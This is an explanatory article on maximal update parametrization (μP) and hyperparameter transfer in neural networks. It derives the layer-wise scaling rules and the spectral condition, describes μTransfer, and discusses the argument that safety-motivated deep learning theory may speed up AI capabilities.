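# Maximal update parametrization, hyperparameter transfer and the capability risk of deep learning theory

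## Background: tuning large networks, and why a theory of training can worry safety researchers

Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for scaling a neural network's starting values and learning rates as the network gets wider. Researchers at Microsoft derived it from a mathematical theory of very wide networks. In 2022, they and collaborators at OpenAI reported that a developer who follows these rules can find good training settings on a small network and reuse them on one more than a hundred times larger, without tuning the larger one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes μP as a notable achievement of modern deep learning theory.

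The result also matters to some AI safety researchers, who study the mathematics of how networks learn because they hope to predict and control what a trained system will do. If this theory made large models cheaper to train, their own work might too, and many of them would not want that. Judging this worry requires some terms from the practice of training.

### What training a network involves

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and passes the new list on. The matrix entries are the network's weights, and the numbers passed between layers are its activations. Width is the number of units in a layer, or the length of its list, and depth is the number of layers. A matrix between two layers of width n holds n² weights, so doubling the width quadruples the number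 of weights there. Practitioners measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which are the weights and the few other numbers that training adjusts. Current language models, most of which use an architecture called the transformer, have billions of parameters.

Before training starts, software fills the weight matrices with random numbers, a step called initialization. The developer chooses the typical size of these numbers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains the usual choice in a guide to μP written with the chip company Cerebras. Each unit in a layer adds up n products of an activation and a weight. If the activations have variance σₓ² and the weights σ_W², and all of them are independent with mean zero, the sum has variance n·σₓ²·σ_W². Setting σ_W² to 1/n makes this variance equal to σₓ², so signals don't grow or shrink as they pass through the layers, whatever the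 layers' width. A parametrization is a rule for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change with the size of the network. Common software uses roughly this initialization by default and applies one learning rate to every layer, a combination researchers call the standard parametrization (SP).

Training then lowers the training loss, a number for how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. A language model has a high loss when it gives a low probability to the word that in fact comes next. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, draws a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient g, which shows how the loss on that batch would respond to a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight a little way downhill:

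w ← w − η·g

The procedure repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The factor η is the learning rate. Training is slow and wastes computation if η is too small. If it is too large, each step overshoots, and the loss may climb without limit.

Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, keeps two running averages for every weight, m of its recent gradients and v of their squares. Leaving aside small corrections, its step is

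w ← w − η·m/√v

Dividing by √v cancels the overall scale of the gradient, so each weight moves by an amount on the order of η whether its gradients are large or tiny. How η should change with width therefore depends on which of the two methods is used.

Training finds a network's weights, but the developer must choose everything else beforehand: the learning rate and how it declines during training, the variance of the initial weights, the number of examples in a batch, and various constant multipliers inside the network. These settings are called hyperparameters, and tuning means choosing them well.

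### Why trial and error fails at scale

Practitioners ordinarily tune a network by training it many times with different hyperparameters and keeping the best result. A grid search tries every combination, so four hyperparameters with five candidate values each require 625 training runs. Random search samples combinations instead and usually needs fewer runs.

Tuning even small models takes considerable compute. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared training methods on models that included sizes of 124 million and 720 million parameters. The team judged that a full grid search would take too much compute and searched more selectively, but still trained about 2,900 models over some 30,000 GPU-hours. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined how much searching a small model needs. The team trained models of 4 million to 268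 million parameters and tested whether the results would show a scaling law, a smooth formula that relates loss to model size and data. With 4 hyperparameter configurations at each size, they saw no law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. The law was clear but imprecise with 64 configurations, and became accurate only with 256. A model of 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single GPU, so a university laboratory could manage 256 attempts at that size.

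Nobody can search like that at full size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That is roughly eight thousand times the GPU-hours of the whole optimizer study, though the chips may not be comparable. 256 such runs would cost about $125 billion. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run of frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. A developer may be able to pay for only one complete run of a network like this, so the hyperparameters have to be right, or nearly right, the first time.

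Developers have plenty of compute for experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The remainder includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments, and the figures measure spending rather than arithmetic operations. Still, they suggest that developers could save money on experiments. A developer can run many small experiments but very few large ones, so it will value anything that makes the small ones more informative about the large ones.

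A developer can tune a small network and use the results to set the hyperparameters of a large one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* expresses the large model's best setting as the small model's best setting multiplied by a ratio of reference values for the two sizes. Copying the setting unchanged assumes that this ratio is one, which is not true in the standard parametrization (SP). In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a plain network with two hidden layers to classify small images and varied its width from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten, and the widest network performed very badly or failed to train when given the best learning rate for the narrowest. They saw the same drift in transformers. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) attributes the problem to the size of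 each update relative to the weights it changes. In SP this proportion shifts as the network widens, so a developer has to find the learning rate again at every scale.

For years, according to EleutherAI's guide, developers usually copied the hyperparameters that earlier teams had published for models of about the same size. They also inherited any tuning mistakes those teams had made on their largest models, and they had nothing to copy when they used a new architecture or optimizer.

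Lourie and colleagues name two more systematic strategies. One is to choose a parametrization that keeps the best hyperparameter values the same at every size, as μP does. The other is to keep the existing parametrization, measure the best values on many small models, and extrapolate from a curve fitted to them, called a fitted hyperparameter law. They also found that larger models were less sensitive to hyperparameter choices. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. If the trend continues, bad tuning will hurt very large models less than experience with small models would suggest, which complicates the case for both strategies. However, their largest model was at least a thousand times smaller than frontier systems, and they acknowledge that the effect might be different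 under μP.

### Capability gains as a side effect of safety research

In the argument below, a capability gain is either an increase in what AI systems can do or a fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Tuning with less computation counts as one, because a developer can use the saved computation to train a bigger model, and because a well-tuned model reaches a lower loss from the same training run. When Microsoft announced its method, its researchers wrote that they could now tune networks "too expensive to train more than once", and that the technique could accelerate research on GPT-3 and potentially larger successors.

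Microsoft's researchers wanted that outcome, but a safety researcher might bring it about without wanting it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general capabilities that arises as a side effect of safety research. General capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. A change that improves a model's score on a safety measure may leave these capabilities where they were, or it may raise them too, which creates an externality. One of their examples is truthfulness. A model becomes more truthful if it is more honest about what it knows, but also if it knows more, and work on increasing its knowledge advances capabilities directly.

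Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that more capable systems have a mixed effect on safety, so a better safety score may not mean less risk overall. They do not hold that capabilities are bad in themselves. They recommend that researchers measure both safety and capabilities and improve the balance between them, and that the more cautious avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Their checklist for research papers includes efficiency, scalability and optimization among the general goals that an author should declare, and a method like μP would fall under these. The AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* has since given students the same advice. It tells them that safety research may unintentionally accelerate capabilities and that they should try to advance safety differentially, meaning faster than the dangerous side of the technology.

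This check suits a new training technique, which researchers can apply to a model and score on two benchmarks. It works much less well for a theorem about the geometry of learning, because the theorem has no benchmark score and any effect it has on capabilities comes later, through other people who find a use for it. Researchers therefore have to judge the capability risk of theory from precedent, and μP is the one readily available.

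Deep learning theory is the mathematical study of how neural networks learn. Its practitioners think it is becoming a science. In their 2026 paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors call this science learning mechanics. Imbue, a company that supported the work, describes the paper as the statement of an emerging discipline. Safety-motivated deep learning theory is the part of this study done to make AI systems safer.

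Singular learning theory (SLT), the most frequent example below, is a theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same function. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues for SLT by comparing AI to the steam engines of the Industrial Revolution, which people had to understand scientifically before they could prevent disasters with them. He wants to use the theory to interpret models after training and to select training data that will produce the intended behaviour. According to SLT, learning can favour a simple, less accurate solution over a more accurate, complex one. Because human values are complex, the position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) warns, training on examples of good behaviour might teach a model a dangerous simplification of them. It argues that to rule this out, developers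 need to understand how data shapes the structure inside a model and how that structure determines the way the model generalises.

Such knowledge might also serve someone with no interest in safety, since anyone who could say which data lead to which structure could presumably use that to build a stronger model. The field discusses this openly. The AXRP podcast's interview with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), included a segment titled "Does singular learning theory advance AI capabilities?"

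### The argument in six premises

People usually raise worries like this in passing, in an interview or a comment thread, and seldom set out the full argument. The version here is a reconstruction, with the steps ordered so that readers can check them. It does not represent the stated position of any particular author.

1. μP made the training of large models more efficient. Efficiency includes both the compute that a developer saves on tuning and any improvement in the final model for the same compute.
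2. Developers of large models used it. A method that stays in the journals does not speed anything up.
3. They needed the theory to get the gain. What matters here is the theory's counterfactual contribution, the part of the effect that would not soon have come about without it, for instance through fitted hyperparameter laws.
4. Deep learning theory turns into training gains often enough that one should expect more of them. This step generalises from μP to the field.
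5. Safety-motivated theory is similar enough to the theory behind μP to produce gains of the same kind.
6. The harm done by the resulting speed-up outweighs what the theory contributes to safety.

Safety researchers should avoid deep learning theory or restrict it, for example by keeping some results unpublished or sharing them only with people they trust.

The claims about μP are the evidence for the argument. If one of them failed, the conclusion would lose its best-known example but would not be shown false, since some other theory might have changed practice where μP did not. The claimed resemblance gives safety researchers a particular reason to stop their own work; without it, they would only have reason to regret what other theorists do. Weighing harm against benefit is a separate judgement, because a person could accept all the earlier premises and still think the benefits justify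 the speed-up. Most of the premises are also matters of degree. Someone who thinks faster progress is extremely dangerous may accept the conclusion even if there is only a one-in-twenty chance that safety-motivated theory yields a large training gain, while someone who expects a great deal from the theory would want that chance to be much higher before giving it up.

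## Maximal update parametrization: the scaling rules and their derivation

The first three premises are about μP itself, so judging them requires knowing its rules and how they are derived. Most of the derivation depends on how quickly a sum of many numbers grows with the number of terms.

### Why the standard parametrization fails after one step

Suppose n random numbers are independent, average zero and have a typical size of one. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and by the central limit theorem the sum has a typical size of √n, which is 100 for 10,000 numbers. If the numbers instead average 0.5, much less cancels, and by the law of large numbers the sum is close to n times the average, or 5,000.

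At initialization a unit's weights are independent of the activations it receives, so its sum of n products is of the cancelling kind, and SP's initial variance of 1/n keeps the result of order one. ("Of order one" means that a quantity neither grows nor shrinks with width. It may be 0.3 or 5.)

Training destroys the independence. When SGD takes a step on a single example, it changes a weight matrix by

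ΔW = −η·g·hᵀ

where h is the list of activations that entered the layer and g is the gradient with respect to the values that left it. If a similar example then passes through the network and produces activations h′, the change in the weights contributes

ΔW·h′ = −η·g·(hᵀh′)

The factor hᵀh′ is again a sum of n products, but h and h′ are similar, so the products are positive on average and the sum grows like n. SP's initial weights are sized for sums whose terms cancel, so they don't offset this growth.

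*Tensor Programs V* illustrates the problem with a linear network of one input x, n hidden units and one output, which is about the smallest network where the problem occurs.

f(x) = VᵀUx

U and V are lists of n weights. In SP the entries of U have variance 1, because each hidden unit receives only one input, and the entries of V have variance 1/n. Let x = 1. The initial output VᵀU is a sum of n independent products, each with variance 1/n, so it has a typical size of one. A step of SGD with learning rate 1 then replaces V by V + θU and U by U + θV, where θ is a number that depends on the example and the loss. Multiplying out gives the new output:

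f = VᵀU + θ·UᵀU + θ·VᵀV + θ²·UᵀV

UᵀU is a sum of n squares that average one, so it is close to n, while VᵀV is close to 1. The last term is small and may have either sign. With θ = 0.1, the step adds about 0.1 × 257 = 25.7 to the output at width 256, and about 0.1 × 8,193 = 819 at width 8,192. The calculation holds θ fixed to isolate the effect of width. In a real network θ would differ from run to run, but its order of magnitude would not depend on n.

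In μP, the entries of V start with variance 1/n², and the learning rates are 1/n for V and n for U. The same step now gives

f = VᵀU + θ·UᵀU/n + θ·n·VᵀV + θ²·UᵀV

Here UᵀU/n is close to 1, and so is n·VᵀV, because VᵀV is a sum of n squares that average 1/n². The step adds about 0.2 to the output at both width 256 and width 8,192.

In SP, no single learning rate suits both layers. Lowering the rate to 1/n keeps the change in the output at about 0.1 at any width, but the hidden units stop learning. Each entry of U, which is typically of size one, changes by θ/n times an entry of V. That is about 0.00002 at width 256 and 0.0000001 at width 8,192. In μP, each entry of U changes by roughly 0.1 at both widths.

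The same conflict appears in transformers. *Tensor Programs V* measured how much several quantities changed over four steps of Adam. In SP, the network's outputs and attention scores changed more in wider models, while the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, changed by the same amount at every width. Lowering the learning rate enough to keep a wide model's outputs stable therefore leaves its embeddings almost untrained. In μP, none of the three changed more in wider models.

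### The rules, layer by layer

μP gives each layer its own learning rate and sets it as high as possible without letting anything grow with width. The rules distinguish weights by their position. Input weights lead from a fixed number of inputs to n units, hidden weights connect n units to n units, and output weights lead from n units to a fixed number of outputs. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, follow the rule for input weights. A layer's fan-in is the number of values that enter it, and its fan-out is the number that leave it.

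| | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | 1/fan-in (same in SP) | 1/n (same in SP) | 1/n² (SP: 1/n) |
| SGD learning rate | n (SP: 1) | 1 (same in SP) | 1/n (SP: 1) |
| Adam learning rate | 1 (same in SP) | 1/n (SP: 1) | 1/n (SP: 1) |

Counting terms is enough to recover every entry. The initial hidden weights enter sums whose terms tend to cancel, so they need a size of 1/√n and a variance of 1/n, as in SP. Training moves the last hidden layer's activations in directions that line up with the output weights. The resulting change in the output is a sum of n terms that tend to share a sign, so each output weight must have size 1/n, and hence variance 1/n². A wide μP network therefore starts with outputs close to zero. A developer can even set the initial output weights to exactly zero, though zeroing the hidden weights would harm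 training.

Adam changes each weight by about η per step. A hidden unit sums n of these changes, each multiplied by an activation, and the products add up rather than cancel, so the unit's value changes by about n·η. To keep this change from growing with width, the learning rate must scale as 1/n. The same scaling applies to the output weights. Input weights have a fixed fan-in, so their learning rate can stay constant.

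In SGD, the size of an update also depends on the size of the gradient. Gradients reach the hidden layers through the output weights, so they have size 1/n. One step changes a hidden weight by about η/n, and a hidden unit sums n such changes, so it moves by about η and the learning rate needs no correction for width. An input weight also changes by about η/n, but a unit sums only a fixed number of these changes, so the learning rate must be n times larger. The gradient of an output weight is the activation it multiplies, which is of order one. The output sums n such changes, so the learning rate must scale as 1/n.

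Suppose a developer widens a network from 256 to 8,192 units, a factor of 32, and trains it with Adam. Under μP, the input learning rate stays the same, while the hidden and output learning rates and the typical size of the initial output weights all fall by a factor of 32. Under SP, all the learning rates stay the same, and the typical size of the initial output weights falls by a factor of only 5.7.

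The rules specify how settings change with width, but not what they should be at any one width. *Tensor Programs V* can therefore make μP coincide with SP at a base width n₀ that the developer chooses, by replacing n in the correction factors with n/n₀. The two parametrizations diverge as the network widens beyond n₀.

Sorting a transformer's weights into the three columns is mostly straightforward. The embedding matrix maps a vocabulary of fixed size to n units, so it holds input weights. The large matrices inside the attention and feed-forward layers hold hidden weights, and the matrix that produces a score for each word in the vocabulary holds output weights. But many transformers use one matrix for both embedding and output, and the table gives different initial variances for the two roles. An equivalent version of μP avoids this conflict by giving the output weights the same initial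 variance and Adam learning rate as the embeddings and multiplying the network's output by 1/n.

Attention needs its own scaling rule. In an attention layer, each position in the text produces a query vector q and a key vector k, both of length d, and the dot product qᵀk determines how much one position draws on another. Transformers usually divide this product by √d, which is right for independent vectors because the d terms in the sum partly cancel and the total grows only like √d. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so qᵀk grows like d, and μP therefore divides by d. If d goes from 64 to 256, the trained dot product grows about fourfold, but dividing by √d would offset only a factor of two.

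### Feature learning and the kernel regime

The term-counting shows that μP keeps every layer learning at a steady size, but not whether other rules would do so as well. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, the fourth paper in the Tensor Programs series and the one that introduced μP, settled this for a whole family of rules that they call abc-parametrizations. Consider a network with L hidden layers of width n, trained with SGD. An abc-parametrization assigns two numbers a and b to each layer and one number c to the whole network:

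- The layer uses the weights W = n^(−a)·w, where w are the numbers that training adjusts.
- The entries of w start with variance n^(−2b).
- The learning rate is η·n^(−c), where η does not depend on width.

The initial weights W have typical size n^(−a−b). The multiplier n^(−a) scales both the gradient of w and the effect of any change in w, so the layer's effective learning rate is η·n^(−c−2a). Raising every a by some amount, lowering every b by the same amount and lowering c by twice that amount therefore leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

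The family contains the parametrizations that theorists had studied before as well as the one in common software:

| | a: input, hidden, output | b: input, hidden, output | c | r | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP with learning rate 1/n | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | ½ | kernel regime |
| Neural tangent | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | ½ | kernel regime |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 0, none, 1 | 0, none, 0 | −1 | 0 | feature learning |
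| μP | −½, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | feature learning |

Substituting the last row into the two expressions for effective size and learning rate gives the SGD rules above. For example, the output weights have an initial size of n^(−1) and a learning rate proportional to n^(−1).

The number r measures how much the network's internal representation moves. During training, the activations of the last hidden layer change by an amount of order n^(−r), where

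r = min(a_out + b_out, 2a_out + c) + c − 1 + min(2a_l + δ_l)

The second minimum runs over all layers l below the output, and δ_l is 1 for the first layer and 0 for the others. Each part of the formula corresponds to a step in the term-counting. The first minimum gives the size of the gradient that comes back through the output weights. The c accounts for the learning rate, the −1 for the sum over n aligned terms, and 2a_l for the layer's multiplier. The δ_l cancels the −1 for the first layer, where the sum has a fixed number of terms.

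If r is negative, the activations grow without bound as the network widens. If r is zero, they change by an amount of order one, which is what Yang and Hu mean by feature learning. Their definition requires only that the representation change, not that the result be useful or intelligible.

If r is positive, the representation stands still in the limit. The network can nevertheless fit its data. In the neural tangent parametrization each of the n hidden activations changes by only about 1/√n, and the output weights have size 1/√n too, but the n small contributions line up and add up to a change of order one in the output. Each step on an example ξₜ with label yₜ then changes the prediction for any other input ξ according to

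f_{t+1}(ξ) = f_t(ξ) − η·K(ξ, ξₜ)·ℒ′(f_t(ξₜ), yₜ)

Here ℒ′ is the derivative of the loss, and K, the neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity between two inputs and stays fixed during training. Training on one input changes the output on another in proportion to their similarity. A parametrization whose infinite-width limit has this form is in the kernel regime.

The mean-field parametrization, which theorists had developed mainly for networks with one hidden layer, defines a network's output as an average over its hidden units. Each unit then has to move by an amount of order one for the average to change. With one hidden layer, this parametrization is the same as μP, apart from the trade-off among a, b and c.

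Yang and Hu call an abc-parametrization stable if its activations start at order one and nothing in the network diverges during training, and nontrivial if its outputs change at all in the limit. They prove that every stable, nontrivial abc-parametrization either learns features or is in the kernel regime, but never both. This doesn't follow from the definitions alone, since one concerns activations and the other concerns the form of the output's evolution. They also prove that μP is the only stable abc-parametrization in which every layer's updates and the initial output weights have the largest possible effect, which is why it is called "maximal update". Other abc-parametrizations can learn features while some of their layers stay at their random initial values in the limit.

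Under SP, the outputs blow up if the learning rate is above order 1/n, and at order 1/n the network is in the kernel regime. Yang and Hu fix this in two steps. First they divide the output by √n, which allows a learning rate of order one and lets the middle layers change appreciably. The first layer still changes by at most 1/n, so they then rescale its parameters to make its gradient n times larger. The result is μP. In a test on small images with networks of two hidden layers, the highest stable learning rate fell like 1/n under SP, as predicted, and stayed constant under μP.

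Yang and Hu consider the kernel regime a fatally flawed model of real networks. If pretraining doesn't change a network's representation, it doesn't help with later tasks, yet language models depend on that help. To illustrate this, they trained Word2Vec, an early method for learning word embeddings from text. In the kernel limit, the embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random, while the feature-learning limit separated cities from states.

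The theorem covers only plain layered networks trained with SGD, and its proof requires the activation function to be either tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. Yang and Hu expect other nonlinear functions to behave the same way. The result does not extend to linear networks, because one with a single hidden layer learns features and follows a kernel at the same time if only its first layer is trained. The theorem also describes the infinite-width limit. An SP network of finite width does learn features, and r = ½ means only that making it 16 times wider cuts the change in its representation during training to about a quarter.

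The assumption that matters most in practice may be that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. In one toy model from the earlier literature, a network with a large learning rate leaves the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width. The theorem does not rule this out. Yang and Hu defended the assumption in 2020 with evidence that a fixed amount of compute is best used to train a large model for a short time. Later experience suggests some caution about long runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research that found copying settings between μP models helped mainly early in training, unless developers also adjusted weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

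The original classification did not cover Adam, which matters more for language models. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends it to Adam and similar optimizers and finds the same division, with μP again on the feature-learning side. A nonlinear counterpart, the operator regime, replaces the kernel regime, and pretraining is just as futile there.

### What the master theorem computes

Tracking sizes by hand works for the first one or two training steps. After that, every activation depends on all the earlier updates, and it is no longer obvious which sums cancel. The Tensor Programs series gives a mechanical procedure for working out the sizes.

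A tensor program is a calculation that starts with random matrices and vectors and then uses only three operations: multiplying a vector by one of the matrices or its transpose, applying a function to vectors entry by entry, and averaging over entries. Running a network forwards, computing gradients and updating weights all break down into these operations, so a training run with a fixed number of steps can be written as one tensor program. This holds for practically any architecture, including transformers.

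The master theorem describes the behavior of such a program as n becomes very large. The entries of each vector look increasingly like independent draws from a single probability distribution, and each average converges to the mean under that distribution. The theorem also gives rules for computing each new distribution from the earlier ones. One can therefore track a random variable that describes a typical unit instead of thousands of units. This gives the exact output of an infinitely wide network for any input after any fixed number of steps.

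Two of the rules are simple. An entrywise function acts on the random variable just as it acts on the entries, and an average becomes an expected value. Matrix multiplication is harder, because training uses the same matrix W in the forward direction and its transpose Wᵀ in the backward direction. After an update, the activations that enter W contain a trace of Wᵀz, where z is an earlier gradient, so the network ends up computing WWᵀz. The i-th entry of this vector is

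zᵢ·Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ² + (cross terms)

The cross terms have random signs and behave like Gaussian noise, but the squares can't cancel. If the entries of W have variance 1/n, the squares add up to about one, so the result contains a copy of z plus noise. A naive use of the central limit theorem would miss this copy, but the master theorem accounts for all such copies.

Yang and Hu checked the procedure on small networks with one or two hidden layers. The infinite-width training curves they computed agreed with the averages of 100 randomly initialized networks of width 1,024 or 4,096. These tests covered only a few training steps, because the computation needed for an exact result generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. They could run more steps on Word2Vec, because the infinite-width limit of a linear network with one hidden layer takes little computation. On analogy questions, such as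 "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?", this infinitely wide network beat every finite network they trained, and the finite networks came closer to it as their width increased.

No developer could use the theorem to predict how a large language model will train. But the μP rules depend only on the power of n with which each quantity grows, not on exact distributions, and a shorter argument is enough to derive these powers.

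### The spectral condition

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, gave such an argument, partly because they felt that few people in the field understood why μP worked. It replaces the separate rules for input, hidden and output weights with one requirement on the spectral norm. The spectral norm of a matrix A, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. Their condition is that for every layer, both the weight matrix and each update to it satisfy

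‖W‖ ~ √(fan-out/fan-in) and ‖ΔW‖ ~ √(fan-out/fan-in)

where ~ means "equal up to a factor that does not depend on width".

Each activation should be of order one, and so should its change during training. A vector of n entries of order one has length of order √n, so a layer receives a vector of length about √fan-in and should produce one of length about √fan-out. The layer must therefore multiply the length of its input by about √(fan-out/fan-in). The weight update must multiply it by a similar factor to change the layer's output by a comparable amount.

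This reasoning works only if the matrix lengthens the layer's input vectors by close to the maximum factor, because most vectors could in principle lie in directions that the matrix shrinks. In the simplest case, an SGD update on one example, the input aligns exactly with the direction that the update lengthens most. The update is ΔW = −η·g·hᵀ, and that direction is h, the layer's input. For random initial weights, a standard result about random matrices shows that a layer at least as wide as its input lengthens any given vector by a factor within a constant of the maximum.

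A matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ has a spectral norm of about σ·(√fan-in + √fan-out). μP sets this norm equal to √(fan-out/fan-in), which determines the initial variance σ². For the SGD learning rate η, Yang and colleagues require each update ΔW to change the loss by order one. That change is roughly the product of ‖ΔW‖ and the norm of the gradient. Since ‖ΔW‖ must also be √(fan-out/fan-in), the gradient must have norm √(fan-in/fan-out). ΔW is η times the gradient, so η must be the ratio of their norms, fan-out/fan-in.

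For Adam, the simplified version without running averages is enough to show the idea. It moves every weight by exactly η, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. On a single example the signs of g·hᵀ are the signs of g times the signs of h, so the update is again a simple product of two vectors, with spectral norm η·√(fan-in × fan-out). Setting this equal to √(fan-out/fan-in) gives η = 1/fan-in. With m inputs and a single output, the results are:

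| | Shape | Required norm | Initial variance | SGD learning rate | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | n × m | √(n/m) | 1/m | n/m | 1/m |
| Hidden weights | n × n | 1 | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Output weights | 1 × n | 1/√n | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/n |

Since m is fixed, these are the rules of *Tensor Programs V*. The input row applies to inputs with entries of order one, such as the pixels of an image. The factor m drops out for language models, which represent each word by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

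SP and the neural tangent parametrization both violate the condition. SP gives the output weights an initial norm of order one where 1/√n is needed, so the outputs blow up once training aligns the activations with those weights. In the neural tangent parametrization, the norm of the updates to the hidden weights shrinks to zero as the network widens. When Yang and colleagues trained networks of several widths, the relative change in weights (by spectral norm) and in activations stayed constant across widths in μP but declined with width in the neural tangent parametrization.

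It also resolves an old puzzle about whether the weights of wide networks move during training. At width 8,192, a hidden weight in μP starts with a typical size of about 0.011, and an update changes it by on the order of 0.0001, about ninety times less, so individual weights barely move. But the initial weights point in random directions, while the update is concentrated on the vectors that actually occur, so both have a spectral norm of order one and affect the activations equally strongly.

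Some optimizers measure updates differently. Adafactor, for example, scales each update so that its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is proportional to that of the weight matrix. Because the update is so concentrated, its effect is too large by a factor of √n. *Tensor Programs V* points out that this error is still smaller than Adam's, which is a factor of n when the learning rate stays constant. This may partly explain why Google's T5 models, trained with Adafactor, could use the same hyperparameters from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, while the GPT-3 models, trained with Adam, needed lower learning rates as they grew.

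The short derivation assumes that updates do not cancel the existing weights, that the activation function preserves the general size of its inputs, and that batch size does not grow with width. Large batches could break the argument because an average over many examples need not line up with any one of them. However, Yang and colleagues found that in networks 300 units wide, even large batches gave updates with an effective rank below 10, out of a possible 300, and that these updates still lined up well with the incoming activations. The elementary argument is not sufficient for Adam with realistic batches, so their proof relies on a result from Tensor Programs about the structure of gradients.

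The rules so far cover width but not how settings should change when a network gains layers. Later work uses the same tools to study depth. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) extends the condition to residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, and derives rules for a range of optimizers when width and depth grow together. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) treats width scaling as well understood for SGD and Adam, and studies depth scaling for Scion, a newer optimizer that directly controls the spectral norm of its updates.

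## Hyperparameter transfer: the procedure, its conditions and why it works

μP is a rule for how settings change with width, and on its own it gives nobody a good learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* turned the rule into a tuning method called μTransfer, which finds good settings on a small network and carries them over to a large one. The derivation of μP shows that updates keep a steady size as a network widens. It doesn't show that the best learning rate stays where it was. That is a separate claim, and μTransfer depends on it.

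### From proxy to target

A developer first writes the target model, the large network to be trained, in μP, then reduces its width, and perhaps its depth, to make a smaller proxy model. The developer trains the proxy many times with different hyperparameters, keeps the combination with the lowest loss, and trains the target with it. *Tensor Programs V* did this for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The target had a width of 4,096 and the proxy a width of 256, which left the proxy with about 40 million parameters.

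The developer copies a master learning rate and uses the μP rules to compute each layer's actual rate from it. Suppose a search with Adam selects a master rate of 0.004, and the proxy's width is the base width. In a target model 16 times wider, the embeddings still have a learning rate of 0.004, but the hidden and output weights have a rate of 0.00025.

One hyperparameter search can serve several target models. For BERT, an older language model from Google, the team tried 256 combinations on a proxy with 13 million parameters and used the best one for both the 110-million and the 350-million-parameter versions.

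The proxy has to behave like the wide target, and several of the team's practical tips address cases where it doesn't. A μP network's random initial outputs are negligible in the target but not in the proxy, where they can change the course of training, so the team recommends starting the output weights at zero. Activation functions that flatten out for large inputs, such as tanh, saturate more often in narrow networks and distort the hyperparameter search. Very small attention heads also interfere with transfer. When the team shrank a transformer until its query and key vectors had only 8 entries, the best attention multiplier became noisy and did not match the wide model's. The two matched when the vectors had at least 128 entries.

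### Two checks on the implementation

μP is easy to implement incorrectly because its scaling rules differ for each kind of weight, and a wrong exponent in one layer raises no error message. *Tensor Programs V* proposes a coordinate check, in which the developer trains networks of several widths for a few steps and plots the average size of the activations in each layer against width. In a correct implementation, no curve grows or shrinks steadily. If the developer forgot to lower the hidden learning rate under Adam, the change in the hidden activations would grow in proportion to width, making it 16 times larger at width 4,096 than at 256. The check takes minutes, but it tests only the scaling with width, so a network with a very poor learning rate can still pass.

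The other check compares training loss across widths. *Tensor Programs V* found that in μP, with hyperparameters held fixed, a wider network's training loss was at least as low as a narrower one's throughout training, apart from random fluctuations. In tests on a four-layer transformer at widths from 256 to 32,768, the only exception was a brief stretch around 100 million training tokens (words or parts of words). In SP with a small learning rate, the pattern held at smaller widths but broke at 2,048. With a large learning rate, wider SP networks could do strictly worse. A developer who sees a wide μP model fall behind a narrow one early in training should therefore suspect a bug.

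Hyperparameters can also be copied from a large model to a small one. The team reproduced a large model's training instability on a small transformer this way, which means such failures can be studied with much less compute.

### Which settings transfer

*Tensor Programs V* divides hyperparameters into those that transfer, those that don't, and those that define the scale of the run. The learning rate and its schedule, momentum, Adam's averaging constants, the initial variance of each layer and the multipliers inside the network transfer across width.

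Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay do not transfer well. Both mainly keep a model from memorizing its training data, and how much of either a model needs depends on the amount of data as well as on the model's size. μP does not account for the amount of data. For the same reason, the team warns that μTransfer may not be enough when developers fine-tune a model on a small dataset.

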